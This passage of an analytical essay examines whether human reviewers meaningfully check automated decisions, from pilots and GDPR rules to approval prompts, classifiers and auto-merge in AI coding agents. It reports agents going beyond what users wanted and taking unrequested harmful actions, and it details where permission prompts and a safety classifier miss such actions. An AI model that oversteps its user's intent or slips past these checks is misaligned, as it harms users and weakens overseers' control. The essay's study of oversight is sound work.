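This method works only if the steps fail independently. A sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves people with 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so the pilot in the cockpit and the one asleep could both pass out before either put on an oxygen mask. Analysts can include that case if they think of it, but a trial of real flights could reveal combinations of failures nobody had imagined.

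EASA's plan to start with two-pilot aircraft partly avoids this problem. Drowsiness is common, and a second pilot can confirm whether a drowsiness alarm was right, so airlines could collect thousands of useful cases without leaving any pilot alone. But they would not learn how a pilot behaves after two hours with no one to talk to.

### When nobody can count the errors

Removing a checker is easier to justify when errors are frequent and measurable than when they are rare and catastrophic. The flight engineer is a partial exception. Airlines could remove that post because two-person jets had already flown for more than 14 years, and because the legal test was only whether two pilots were enough. Nobody has a comparable record for airliners with one pilot awake, and manufacturers must first prove that flying this way is as safe as flying with two.

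This way of deciding can preserve a useless role, because even if the second pilot contributed nothing in cruise, no affordable trial could prove it. Requiring equivalent safety also leaves out the cost of employing the second pilot. Suppose one-pilot cruise raised the risk of a fatal accident from 0.2 to 0.4 per million flights, and each accident caused $2 billion of harm. The extra risk would cost society $400 a flight. If a smaller crew saved $1,000 a flight, the change would fail EASA's test but pass an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. The argument for the stricter test is that nobody knows whether the risk would double or rise tenfold, and a tenfold rise would cost $3,600 a flight, more than the smaller crew saved.

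Frequent errors have the opposite danger, because a regulator may approve removing the second person based on the wrong measure. In the Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than under double reading, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 may be tumours caught years early, which is a benefit. Others may be tumours that would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. A programme that judged AI by detection alone would count both as successes. Interval cancers are a better measure, but screening is meant to prevent deaths, which take much longer to count. The trial also couldn't show whether radiologists who rely on AI for years keep their own skill.

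A screening programme that wrongly removed the second reader could discover the mistake and reverse it. If it screens 100,000 women a year, it should expect about 176 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) among them, so a doubling would be obvious by the time those women were next screened, about two years later. An airline regulator that wrongly allowed one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise might wait decades for accident figures to show the mistake.

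## Do legally required human reviewers still check anything?

European regulators would not let airlines leave one pilot alone during cruise without proof that this was as safe as having two. Laws on lending, welfare and health insurance also require human reviewers, but they seldom require proof that those reviewers catch mistakes.

### How the law puts a person in the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, explains that this is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Mondaq lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under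 the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

Because the ban covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation can escape it by adding a person. European data protection regulators therefore advised in 2018 that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture doesn't count. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2023 ruling on Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic.

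The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay, argued that it made no decisions because the lender decided what to do with the score. According to the National Law Review, the court rejected this argument and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* highlights the finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A bank employee's involvement therefore did not take the score outside Article 22. The CJEU left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

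To decide whether the bank "draws strongly" on the score, a court needs to know how bank staff used it as well as how often they agreed with it, because frequent agreement doesn't prove that they copied it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and welfare. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The strictest rule covers facial recognition and similar remote identification. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.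 None of these provisions sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties have not started yet. In May, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a new timetable for high-risk systems (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Council approved it in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it took effect in July (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

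In the United States, some state laws require clinicians to take part in insurance decisions. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and they must first consider the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. Both laws therefore prohibit a doctor from signing a denial produced by software without reading it.

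### What the EU and Britain are changing

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the proposal would abandon the general prohibition. Several member states also resisted. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), presented a compromise that kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions.

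The compromise still loosens the exception for contracts. Under its recital 38, an explanatory passage that guides courts, a fully automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), contains the same change. A lender with a full staff of loan officers could then automate its refusals and involve a person only when an applicant asked for one.

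The amendments are not yet law. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced an agreed negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects it to do so in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

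Britain has already gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the UK version of Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in February 2026. The general restriction now covers only significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Organisations may fully automate other significant decisions if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

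A British lender therefore has less reason to keep a nominal reviewer, because an ordinary refusal is now lawful without one. Whether applicants lose anything depends on how carefully the old reviewer read their files and how many applicants now ask for a review. If they behave like American patients, few will ask for one.

### How 12 minutes becomes 72 seconds

A required review can gradually become a formality. Suppose a reviewer in a welfare office used to check 40 cases in an eight-hour day, spending 12 minutes on each. The office then installs software that prepares decisions much faster, and her load rises to 400 cases a day. She now has 72 seconds for each case if she never takes a break.

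If a proper reading still takes 12 minutes, she can read 40 files a day and must sign the other 360 unread. If the machine gets 5% of cases wrong, the day's 400 files contain 20 errors, and on average only two will be in the files she reads. To have every file read properly again, the office would need ten reviewers, which might use up most of the savings from the software.

A human review can be useful even if the average time per case is low. In an eight-hour day, a reviewer could spend 30 seconds on each of 380 routine cases and 14½ minutes on each of the 20 that looked doubtful. This works if she can recognise a doubtful case in 30 seconds.

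Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that such shortcuts fail when general-purpose AI writes the analysis. Their subject is British policing, where AI might summarise evidence or sort incoming reports. A risk score leaves the officer to add context the machine lacks, but a fluent case summary replaces the officer's own analysis, so anyone checking it must already know the right answer or work it out again. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation can have the full time savings or meaningful oversight, but not both.

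The argument is convincing for omissions, because a supervisor can't discover what a summary left out without reading the original documents. It is too strong for mistakes that are easy to check, such as a wrong date in a summary that links to the source. An office could keep some of its savings by having software show the evidence for each statement, but the reviewer would still need time to look for what was missing.

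### Robo-signing

In many American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and someone must swear to the facts of the debt in an affidavit. Defaults rose sharply after 2007, and mortgage companies needed far more of these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed roughly 10,000 foreclosure documents a month. That is about 63 seconds per document, assuming 22 eight-hour workdays a month. He acknowledged that he had no personal knowledge of much of what he swore to. The practice became known as robo-signing.

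GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders soon paused foreclosures too. The company described the defects as procedural and said it did not believe anyone had wrongly lost a home. Federal regulators then examined about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 mortgage companies. Their 2011 report supported part of GMAC's defence, because the borrowers in the sample were seriously behind on their payments. But it also described a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, some of which an attentive signer could have stopped. In some of these cases, the borrower was in bankruptcy or had qualified for a trial loan modification.

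In February 2012 the five largest mortgage companies, including GMAC's parent, Ally Financial, reached a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over false affidavits and other abuses. The settlement required anyone signing future affidavits to review the records supporting them. Lorraine Brown, who had run the document company DocX, pleaded guilty over more than a million fraudulently signed documents and received a five-year prison sentence.

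By ProPublica's account, which Cigna disputes, the company's doctors worked far faster than GMAC's Stephan. At their reported 1.2 seconds a claim, they would finish the welfare reviewer's 400 cases in eight minutes. GMAC is the clearer example of drift, because the rule on affidavits stayed the same while foreclosures multiplied, whereas Cigna's managers deliberately designed a process for signing in batches. The legal outcomes also differ so far, as no court has decided whether Cigna's process broke the law. A false affidavit misleads a court directly, but the patients suing Cigna have to show that the company broke its duties under their health plans.

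### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Stephan and Cigna's doctors had almost no time to check anything. Experiments can show what happens when reviewers have enough time.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which was correct throughout for one group and contained deliberate errors in three cases for the other. Doctors could ignore the advice and consult other sources. The group given correct advice scored 84.9% and the group given errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, but not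 whether doctors are better off with AI.

Wilson and colleagues found an even stronger effect in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to choose between job applicants of different races. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When the AI's recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases. The participants were recruited online and had nothing at stake, so professional recruiters might resist more. But in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by Gaudeul and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were as likely to follow a system designed to discriminate as one designed to be fair.

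Reviewers are also less likely to disagree when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions if they had to correct each error they flagged. Many offices create the same incentive by letting staff approve with one click but asking them to justify a refusal in writing.

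None of these experiments shows that people add nothing. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges setting bail saw an algorithm's risk assessment in only some cases. The assessment did not significantly improve their decisions, and the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judges.

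Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. A law that requires a reviewer everywhere will therefore improve some decisions and worsen others. Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure of such a law, which may exist to catch a few disastrous errors or to give people a hearing.

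Researchers first studied automation bias in cockpits. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. Students whose automated aid failed to announce certain events missed 41% of them, while students without an aid missed 3%. Dratsch and colleagues found the same bias in radiologists in 2023, when they showed 27 of them mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the rating was correct and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial still found more cancers with AI, because an aid that is usually right can help more often than it misleads.

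The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child-welfare staff there used an algorithm to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time it displayed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong. Staff had also heard the callers and could look up the family's records, so, like the Wisconsin judges, they had information that the algorithm did not use. The reviewer in the welfare office has little chance to gather such information in 72 seconds.

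### False assurance and misplaced blame

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because agencies and vendors can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Without that person, the agency might have had to fix the algorithm or give it up.

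Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow it. Aircraft manufacturers face a similar burden when they want to remove a pilot. This requirement could delay algorithms that make better decisions than the current staff, unless the agency had to meet the same standard for its existing process.

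In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued that when nominal oversight of an automated system fails, the human operator takes the blame. She compared the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions for which they had little practice. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped their role.

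In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her inattention was a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely needs intervention.

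In the robo-signing cases, by contrast, the companies paid most of the penalties, and Brown was an executive who had organised the signing. Blame is more likely to fall on those above the signers when records show how many cases each signer had to handle, because a court is unlikely to believe that one person read 10,000 files a month.

### What a nominal post preserves

Even a nominal reviewer gives people a legal claim that they would not have against a fully automated process. Abolishing every review that has become a formality, as these criticisms seem to support, would remove that claim.

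For example, in a robo-signing case, Thomas Cox, a volunteer lawyer for Nicolle Bradbury, who was fighting to keep her home in Maine, questioned Stephan under oath about his signature. Cox could do this because a person had to swear to the debt. If the court had accepted a computer printout, there would have been no false oath to expose. Part of the suit against Cigna likewise survived because the company's own rules require a doctor's evaluation. Required signatures also leave records, and ProPublica could calculate the 1.2-second average only because Cigna had logged its doctors' work.

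It is also easier to strengthen an existing post than to create a new one. The 2012 mortgage settlement kept the signers and changed what they had to do. An insurer could give its medical directors more time without waiting for a legislature, which would help if they still had the skill to use it. Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, argue that current rules assume people can oversee systems but do nothing to develop that ability. They propose teaching it, from general schooling to professional training. Their paper is theoretical and does not test such teaching, and the Pakistani doctors' results suggest that training alone may not be enough.

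This defence depends on someone eventually examining the records. Many homeowners never contested their foreclosures, and courts accepted Stephan's signatures until a few lawyers questioned them. In the meantime, the false assurance Green worries about did harm. A nominal reviewer's post is worth keeping if an outsider can test it and the organisation must act on the result.

### Testing whether the review is real

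In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for banks that use AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as updating a loan file. Hsu is a former head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Their draft sorts agents into tiers by how independently they work. In tier T2, a person approves every important action. To claim T2, a bank needs logs showing that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. Having software that requests approval isn't enough. If reviewers consistently approve by reflex, the agent moves to T3, where it handles the whole task and flags uncertain cases for human help. The reviewers then count as being on the loop at most, rather than in it.

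The draft recommends examining how approval times vary, how often reviewers edit or reject actions, and how many planted errors they catch. It doesn't specify what results a bank must achieve, so each measure needs a standard for comparison.

The reviewer's override rate can be judged against the machine's error rate, which a separate team can estimate by carefully rechecking a random sample of cases. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer overrules it in 0.2%, she catches at most 4% of its errors, even if every override is right. If her rate is near 5%, the team would still have to recheck some of her overrides, since she may be overruling correct decisions.

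A very short **time per case** can prove that a review is nominal, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A long time doesn't prove that the review is real, because a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have left the file open while doing something else. The spread of times is more informative than the average. In the welfare office, 400 approvals of about 72 seconds each would suggest that the reviewer gives hard cases no extra attention.

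Planted errors, which the EDPS also recommends, measure a reviewer's catch rate directly. Hsu and colleagues would intercept each one before it took effect. At 400 cases a day, 30 planted errors a month would add only about one case for every 290. If a reviewer missed all 30, her true catch rate would almost certainly be below about 10%. If she caught 18, it would probably be between 40% and 77%, and narrowing that range would take more months of results.

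Planted errors test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistakes testers thought to plant. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, so testers should copy real ones found in appeals and audits. The office should measure catch rates at the normal workload, because a reviewer who finds 80% of errors with 12 minutes a case may find very few in 72 seconds. The office could compare the two rates to work out how many cases a day she can actually review.

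## Which human approvals are being removed from AI coding work, and which are coming back?

Software companies can study their reviewers more easily than a welfare office can, because the companies' tools record who approved each change, when, and with what comments. These records have become more important as AI coding agents write more of the code. These programs take an instruction such as "fix the login page", then edit files, run commands and test the result. They usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can read before someone merges it into the main code.

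### From plan to release

A person can stop an agent's change at five points.

| Checkpoint | What the person decides | What is happening to it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Whether the agent is about to build the right thing | People still use it and often say no |
| Command | Whether the agent may take a particular action, such as deleting a file | Automatic checks are replacing it |
| Code review | Whether the finished code is correct and easy to maintain | People read a smaller share, and AI reviewers read most changes |
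| Merge | Whether the change may join the main code | Some firms approve low-risk changes automatically |
| Release | Whether customers should get the change, and how quickly | Some firms keep a person here, and others release in stages |

### The permission prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

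Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, so they were willing to disagree when the question seemed worth their time. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

More experienced users also approve less by hand. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to an Anthropic study reported by the technology news site The Decoder. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5%. Anthropic's explanation is that they had stopped approving each step and instead intervened when something went wrong, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop. People who reach 750 sessions may also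 have trusted the tool more from the start.

Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, suggest that a decision may be safe to automate when people repeatedly approve similar actions. But an experiment by Anthropic shows that relying on approvals alone could lead to automating dangerous commands too. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

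Anthropic replaced the prompt with an AI classifier, which blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have blocked 943, and for these testers the prompt was close to a nominal checkpoint.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if people leave it running for longer. Its data from real use agree with the test results but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

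### What replaces the prompt

In the design that Anthropic first described, the agent could read files and edit code inside the project without approval, because developers can inspect and undo such edits later. Most other actions went to the classifier, which worked in two stages. The first made a quick yes-or-no decision and leaned towards blocking, so it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reconsidered the flagged actions and reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%.

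The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to it overwriting the project's history.

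Anthropic conceded that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. The later experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured how typical users behave, not how well a careful user could do.

A sandbox confines the agent to an isolated part of the computer, which avoids the need to judge each action. But someone has to configure it for every new capability, and the agent is no longer isolated once it needs network access. The classifier takes less work to maintain. After it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

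On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Large business customers still had to opt in, so that their administrators could review the change. The company still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Twice the code, the same readers

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had ordered a doubling of output with AI in June 2025. By April 2026 the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 at the start of 2025. The company also had more active developers, so its total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

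The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a human review that included a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 in April 2026. Applying these shares to that growth, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more code than before, but the amount of code grew faster than they could read it.

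Thorough review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That cutoff peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved again because it put fewer changes through this kind of review. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

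Even so, developers did not later revert (undo) a larger share of changes. If lighter human review had let through many more obviously broken changes, reverts should have become more common. He and colleagues take the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The flat revert rate doesn't show that the human reviews were useless. As in the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI review expanded as human review shrank, so the software may have caught what people used to catch. Reverts also happen only after someone notices a problem. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never be reverted. The revert rate also doesn't measure how well developers understand their colleagues' code, which they learn partly by reviewing it.

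Public projects show a less uniform decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that had no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. Among "fleet operators", developers who direct many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before these tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other developers.

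*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review. Among these, pull requests from developers who owned little of the code received less scrutiny than those from core members. The reverse was true of pull requests written without AI.

Anthropic has the same bottleneck. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's code output per engineer grew 200% in a year, and that customers say many of their own pull requests get only a skim. Anthropic now runs AI reviewers on nearly all of its pull requests, and the share with substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. These reviewers can't approve a change, which Anthropic describes as "still a human call". People therefore have to approve a lot of machine-written work. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq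 from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) reports that an agent now lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

### Vercel stops requiring review

The web-hosting company Vercel went further and let software approve changes. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a code repository that contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards. Developers there submit more than 400 pull requests a week, and until recently each one needed a person's approval. Pull requests took an average of 29 hours to go from ready to merged. Reviewers approved 52% of changes without a comment and 18% in under five minutes.

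Vercel had an AI model sort code changes by risk. Changes that affect logins, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity are high-risk and still need a human reviewer. Changes to styling, documentation, tests and the like are low-risk, and the software can approve them. A person must also review any change to more than 100 files or to code with designated owners, whatever risk level the model assigns.

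Vercel introduced this in three steps. The model first labelled changes without affecting anything, then showed its reasoning to engineers, and finally began approving them. The company decided in advance to stop the experiment if the revert rate tripled. The average time to merge fell to 10.9 hours.

Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review, and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that skipping review is harmless. At the same revert rate as the reviewed changes, the unreviewed ones would have had between two and three reverts on average, and none about 7% of the time. Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed, and may have picked the ones they were least sure about. Reading a random sample of the unreviewed changes afterwards would be a better test, because it could find faults that hadn't yet caused trouble.

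The model also mislabels about 8% of security changes as low-risk, though the rule on designated owners may catch some of these.

The results for risky changes are a stronger argument for the new system. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. The wait for a first review of large risky changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9, and reviewers raised a security concern on 27.2% of risky changes, up from 6.3%. Part of that rise may come from the label itself, which prompted reviewers to look for danger. However, the only rollback linked to an incident during the experiment involved a change that the model had marked as high-risk and a person had then approved.

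Vercel's description of its old mandatory review as "theater" is too strong, because 48% of the reviews produced comments and a reviewer who left none may still have read the code.

### MewDesign keeps three approvals

MewDesign, which sells an AI design tool, uses agents to plan, write and review code. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who all work for the company, explain in *Loop Engineering* that a person must still approve the plan, then the exact version of the code that goes to a test system, and finally the release to customers. Agents may not change customers' data, payment logic or permissions on their own.

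Each approval covers only one version of the code, so any later change voids it and stops the process. The company adopted this rule after code had changed between approval and use. In one July 2026 case, an edit arrived after a version had passed its tests. The reviewing agent did not rely on the earlier test results, and the change had to go through the gate again.

In another part of the same case, waiting for approvals took up about 44% of the 8 hours 59 minutes between the finished plan and the verified test release. The plan waited 2 hours 46 minutes for a valid approval, partly because the first reply didn't use the exact wording the system required. The test version waited another 1 hour 10 minutes.

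Pang and colleagues keep people involved in decisions that have serious consequences or depend on what the product should do. They say agents should get more authority only when the company has better ways to verify the agents' work. Their evidence shows that this arrangement can operate, but not that it is safer than Vercel's. They examined about three days of records from one product, with no comparison group, and the system's main designer did the analysis. Of the five changes that reached the test gate, three went through and two stopped.

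### Did Amazon bring back a human check?

The most prominent report of a restored checkpoint in 2026 is disputed. In March, Amazon called its retail engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), based on a briefing note seen by the Financial Times, reports that the company had identified a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault affected a lot of the business. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said safeguards for new uses of the technology were "not yet fully established". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

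Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement. It said only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI-written code had caused none of them. The note is still evidence of what worried people inside the company, but it doesn't establish that a new checkpoint exists.

If Amazon did add the sign-off, its value would depend on how much time senior engineers had for it. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reports that the company had cut more than 30,000 jobs since October 2025. A senior engineer with 80 changes to approve each week and five hours for reviews could give each one less than four minutes, and the sign-off could become a formality, like the overloaded welfare reviewer's.

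### Why software firms remove checks so quickly

Removing a software checkpoint can be as simple as changing a setting. The New York Stock Exchange needed more than two years to automate its specialists' manual step. Anthropic spent months testing its classifier, but the new default took effect a week after the announcement. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting its model before engineers saw the labels, and each risk assessment costs about five cents. When removing a check is this quick and inexpensive, a firm has little reason to keep it once the reviewer's time and the delay cost the firm more than the check saves.

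Few outsiders can stop companies from removing human approvals from coding work. Some state laws require a doctor to review an insurance denial, but most commercial software is not covered by a similar rule, and a programmer needs no licence to approve code. Unions negotiated over locomotive firemen for decades, but few programmers have a union contract that protects code review.

Most mistakes are also easy to undo. A developer can restore the previous version of a web page in minutes, whereas a railroad can't reverse a derailment. Most of the remaining checks cover actions that are harder to reverse. Anthropic designed its classifier to block destructive actions and actions that reach outside the user's own systems, and Vercel still requires a person for changes to payments and stored data.

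Firms also learn quickly from frequent errors. Vercel reverted 0.39% of its reviewed low-risk changes. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 2,600 pull requests, or about 11 weeks at the roughly 230 a week that the repository merges without review. Detecting a doubling in the rate of crew-related airline accidents would take 5.8 million flights. Firms can learn this quickly only from faults that someone notices soon after release.

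### What keeps the remaining approvals in place

Audit rules may be less of an obstacle to automatic approval than many firms assume. Companies that store other firms' data often undergo a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside accountant reports on how well they protect it. Vercel says such frameworks require a firm to authorise, document and test its changes through a consistent process, but don't specifically require one person to check another's work. Vercel's AI model writes a reason for every decision, whereas half of the old human approvals had no explanation.

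Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the customer-service software company asked its auditors whether its records would satisfy SOC 2 and other standards before it expanded automatic approval. The engineer who releases a change remains accountable for it and must watch how it performs. Both accounts come from companies that wanted to automate, and an auditor for a bank or hospital might be stricter. Anthropic's advice to its customers is more cautious. It recommends that every part of the code have a human owner who must approve changes, and that approvals lapse when someone adds new code.

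Customers can keep a human checkpoint in place even when auditors would not require it. Business buyers often ask for a SOC 2 report before signing, so a firm that lost its clean report could lose sales. If a firm has promised in a contract that a person will approve each change, it has to renegotiate with that customer before automating that approval.

Outages give firms a more direct reason to keep people involved. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, cites a report that four in five organisations have had an outage caused by AI code. This shows that the problem is common, but not that AI code fails more often than human code. A firm that releases thousands of changes will probably have an outage whoever writes them.

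Routine changes can do a great deal of damage. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's cloud office services failed worldwide for about a day, and the next day the FAA halted every departing flight in the United States for more than four hours. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either failure to AI, but in both cases a routine change started a problem that existing safeguards failed to contain. A system like Vercel's, which decides who needs to review a change by how risky it appears, is vulnerable to such failures.

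Some firms therefore put their main check at release. According to InfoQ (2026), engineers at Rootly, which makes software for managing outages, turn on a new feature for their own team first, then for a few customers, then for 10% and finally for everyone. If a fault appears at the 10% stage, nine in ten customers never see it. Staged release limits the damage from a crash or a broken page, but a slow leak of customer data could pass through every stage before anyone noticed.

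## Can a human checkpoint be restored after it has been removed?

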